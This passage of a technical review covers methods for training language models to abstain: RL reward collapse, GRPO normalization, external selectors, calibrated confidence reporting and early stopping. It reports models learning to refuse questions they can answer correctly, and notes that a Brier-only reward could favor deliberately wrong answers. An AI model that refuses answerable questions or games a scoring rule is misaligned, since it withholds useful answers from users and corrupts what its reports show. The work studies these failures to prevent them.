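Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer an explanation for this loss of control. Suppose a model answers with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is a number that training adjusts. A right answer earns 1 point, an error costs $\lambda$ and an abstention earns 0. Training usually also includes a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, which is meant to keep the model close to its starting point $v_0$. If the answer has a chance $q$ of being right, the push on $v$ is

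$$\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,\big[(1+\lambda)q-\lambda-\beta(v-v_0)\big].$$

The factor in front multiplies both the reward and the KL penalty. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore hardly changes, even with the KL penalty that should pull it back.

The model may stop answering even questions it usually gets right, because its decisions on different questions share the same weights. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and the model has a 10% chance of being right on 60% of the questions and a 90% chance on the rest. The average reward for answering is −0.8 on the hard questions and 0.8 on the easy ones, or −0.16 overall. If the model can't yet tell the two kinds apart, training makes it less likely to answer either kind.

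Che and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They selected 500 questions that it could answer and trained it on a mixture of questions on which always answering loses points. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering the 500 questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, although it still got 94–97% of them right when forced to answer. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability fell just as quickly, but the model began answering again after more than 6,000 steps.

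GRPO can also remove the effect of the penalty's size. If one of eight responses is an answer and the other seven are abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation gives the answer an advantage of 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, however large the penalty. Training then favours answering whenever the model is right more than half the time, although with $\lambda=4.5$ the threshold should be 82%.

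For questions that a model rarely answers, TruthRL's three rewards would all lead to the same threshold of 0.5, which could explain part of what Zhang and colleagues saw. But their models still answered between 19% and 92% of the questions, so the models had not collapsed. Che and colleagues didn't test TruthRL, but they note that its usual reward already implies a threshold of 0.5.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that the signal can also vanish when a model never abstains. If all eight responses in a group are answers, a higher penalty for answering lowers every reward by the same amount, and comparing rewards within the group cancels out the change.

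Qwen3-14B was trained with four versions of reinforcement learning and given the required threshold in the prompt. Raising that threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage on TriviaQA by only about two points, even for a version trained with several thresholds. A separately trained selector, a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter), reads the question and the proposed answer as text and estimates whether the answer is right. The same increase in threshold lowered the selector's coverage from about 41% to 21%.

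The selector also did better than a calibrated P(True) score. Averaged over the two thresholds, the selector had 30.9% coverage and 14.5% selective risk, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for P(True). The best of the four reinforcement learning versions answered 27.6% of questions with a risk of 22.1%, but the differences among the versions were too uncertain to show which training choices helped. The comparison between reinforcement learning and the selector is uneven because reinforcement learning used only 504 training questions, while the selector used 2,000.

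On NQ, the selector's risk was 43%, too high for either threshold. Under a score that penalizes errors according to the threshold, it did slightly worse than a system that never answers. Some of these errors came from grading by exact string matching. In an audit of 150 responses from both datasets, reviewers accepted 40 that the automatic grader had marked wrong. Even after these corrections, the selector had no demonstrable advantage on NQ over a system that never answers.

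### Teaching the model to report its confidence

A developer can also train the model to report a probability and apply the abstention threshold outside the model. Che and colleagues recommend this because the model then answers every training question and can't learn to avoid them. They use a Brier score to grade the reported probability and add a separate reward for right answers. Without the second reward, training could favor wrong answers. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, but it could reach a perfect 0 by always answering wrongly and reporting 0%.

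Training this way raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. A linear classifier read the model's confidence from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, not from written output, so the experiment also supports keeping a classifier and a threshold outside the model.

Xi and colleagues taught a model to write a confidence score based on its hidden states. They sampled 20 responses to each training question from Qwen3-14B and scored them with their hidden-state classifier, which was much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. They then replaced the stated confidence in each response with the classifier's score. In one example, the model had wrongly named York as the first British European City of Culture with a confidence of 85, which they changed to 66. Finally, they fine-tuned the pretrained version of Qwen3-14B,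 from before its instruction and reasoning training, on 10,000 of the edited responses.

On the three question sets not used in training, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113. It fell further, to 0.099, when all 20 responses to a question carried their average score. This fits the earlier finding that the classifier mostly detects which questions the model can answer. Fine-tuning on unedited responses left the ECE at 0.522, so nearly all of the improvement came from the new confidence numbers.

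Labels taken from the model's actual success rate on each question measured that rate more accurately but worked less well, with an ECE of 0.227. Xi and colleagues suggest that the classifier's scores are easier to learn because they depend only on what the hidden states already contain. A model may have to memorise the rest of the variation in success rates, which doesn't help with new questions.

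The competing method ConfTuner trains only the final confidence number. Its ECE on the new question sets was slightly higher, at 0.125, but it ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.815 against 0.785 for the question-level labels. ConfTuner might therefore be the better choice for abstention with a tuned threshold. However, in about a fifth of its responses the model also mentioned a confidence while reasoning, and in 28% of these the two numbers differed by more than 20 points. Xi and colleagues had edited both numbers, so their method almost never produced such contradictions.

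### Abstention training without graded answers

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, asked whether abstention training needs graded answers. They ranked training questions by the average log-probability of the model's answer tokens, then trained the model to say "I'm not sure" to the lowest-ranked questions and to repeat its own answer to the rest. They compared this with a version that chose which questions to abstain on by whether the model had answered them correctly.

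The table shows the error rates among the answers given by three of their six models, at roughly equal coverage.

| Model | Before training | With graded answers | Without graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% |

Asaria and colleagues detected no difference between the two methods on any model, but they warn that this doesn't show the methods are equally good. The samples are small. One model answered only 8% of the 700 test questions, which leaves a margin of error of about ±12 points. They also didn't compare the trained models with a plain threshold on the same log-probabilities, which would require no training.

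The method can't correct confident errors and may reinforce them. When a wrong answer has a high probability, the model trains on that answer as if it were right. The model gave a wrong answer that the signal did not flag on 36% of the test questions.

### Stopping before the answer is finished

A model that reasons at length may generate thousands of tokens before the system withholds its answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to estimate the probability, after each token, that the finished answer will be right. The network takes the hidden state at that token as input and is trained on whether the completed attempt was right. If stopping is worth 0.3 and a right answer is worth 1, the system stops as soon as the estimate falls below 0.3.

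With perfect estimates, this rule never does worse on average than always finishing. It can still stop an attempt that would have recovered, and a noisy estimate has hundreds of chances to fall below the threshold by mistake. Davidov and colleagues write that valuing a stop less gives higher accuracy among the finished answers, but their rule implies the opposite, because valuing a stop less lowers the threshold and lets more doubtful attempts continue.

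Phi-3 normally got 16% right on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. When the method abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the baseline methods. For Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best baseline. Deciding from the question alone saves the most tokens, because the model generates nothing for a rejected question. At this abstention rate, the method saved 92–95% as many.

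### What each design requires

| Design | Hidden states needed in use | Graded answers for training | Extra work per question | To change coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state classifier | yes | yes | very little | move the threshold |
| Semantic entropy | no | no | ten more answers and comparisons | move the threshold |
| R-Tuning or TruthRL | no | yes | none | train again |
| Abstention training from log-probabilities | no | no | none | train again |
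| Stating the classifier's score | no | yes | a few tokens | move the threshold |
| Stopping during reasoning | yes | yes | less than a full answer when it stops | move the threshold |

With any design, the developer needs graded answers to choose a threshold for a particular error rate or to check that the system meets that rate.

Training a classifier requires far less grading than reinforcement learning. For one of Zhang and colleagues' larger datasets, a classifier needs about 10,000 graded answers. Reinforcement learning went through the same questions eight times with five responses each, so the judge model graded about 400,000 responses. Their approach of training for accuracy first needs just as much grading, but many developers already do such training for other reasons. A developer who can't do it can still put a classifier on the existing model, and this alone outperformed R-Tuning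 and UCPO.

Control over coverage matters most when one model serves several purposes. A quiz app and a medical service could use the same accuracy-trained model with different thresholds, whereas TruthRL would require a separate model for each. Changing TruthRL's reward also might not produce the coverage either service needs. Deciding abstention outside the model also keeps the answers intact, so when requirements change, a developer can release answers that the old threshold withheld.

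Training abstention into the weights has an advantage when other people will run the model. A company that publishes an open-weight model can't make users install a classifier or choose a sensible threshold, but a model trained to say "I don't know" will do so wherever they run it. Training the model to state a calibrated confidence with every answer keeps part of this advantage and still lets each user decide how much confidence to require.
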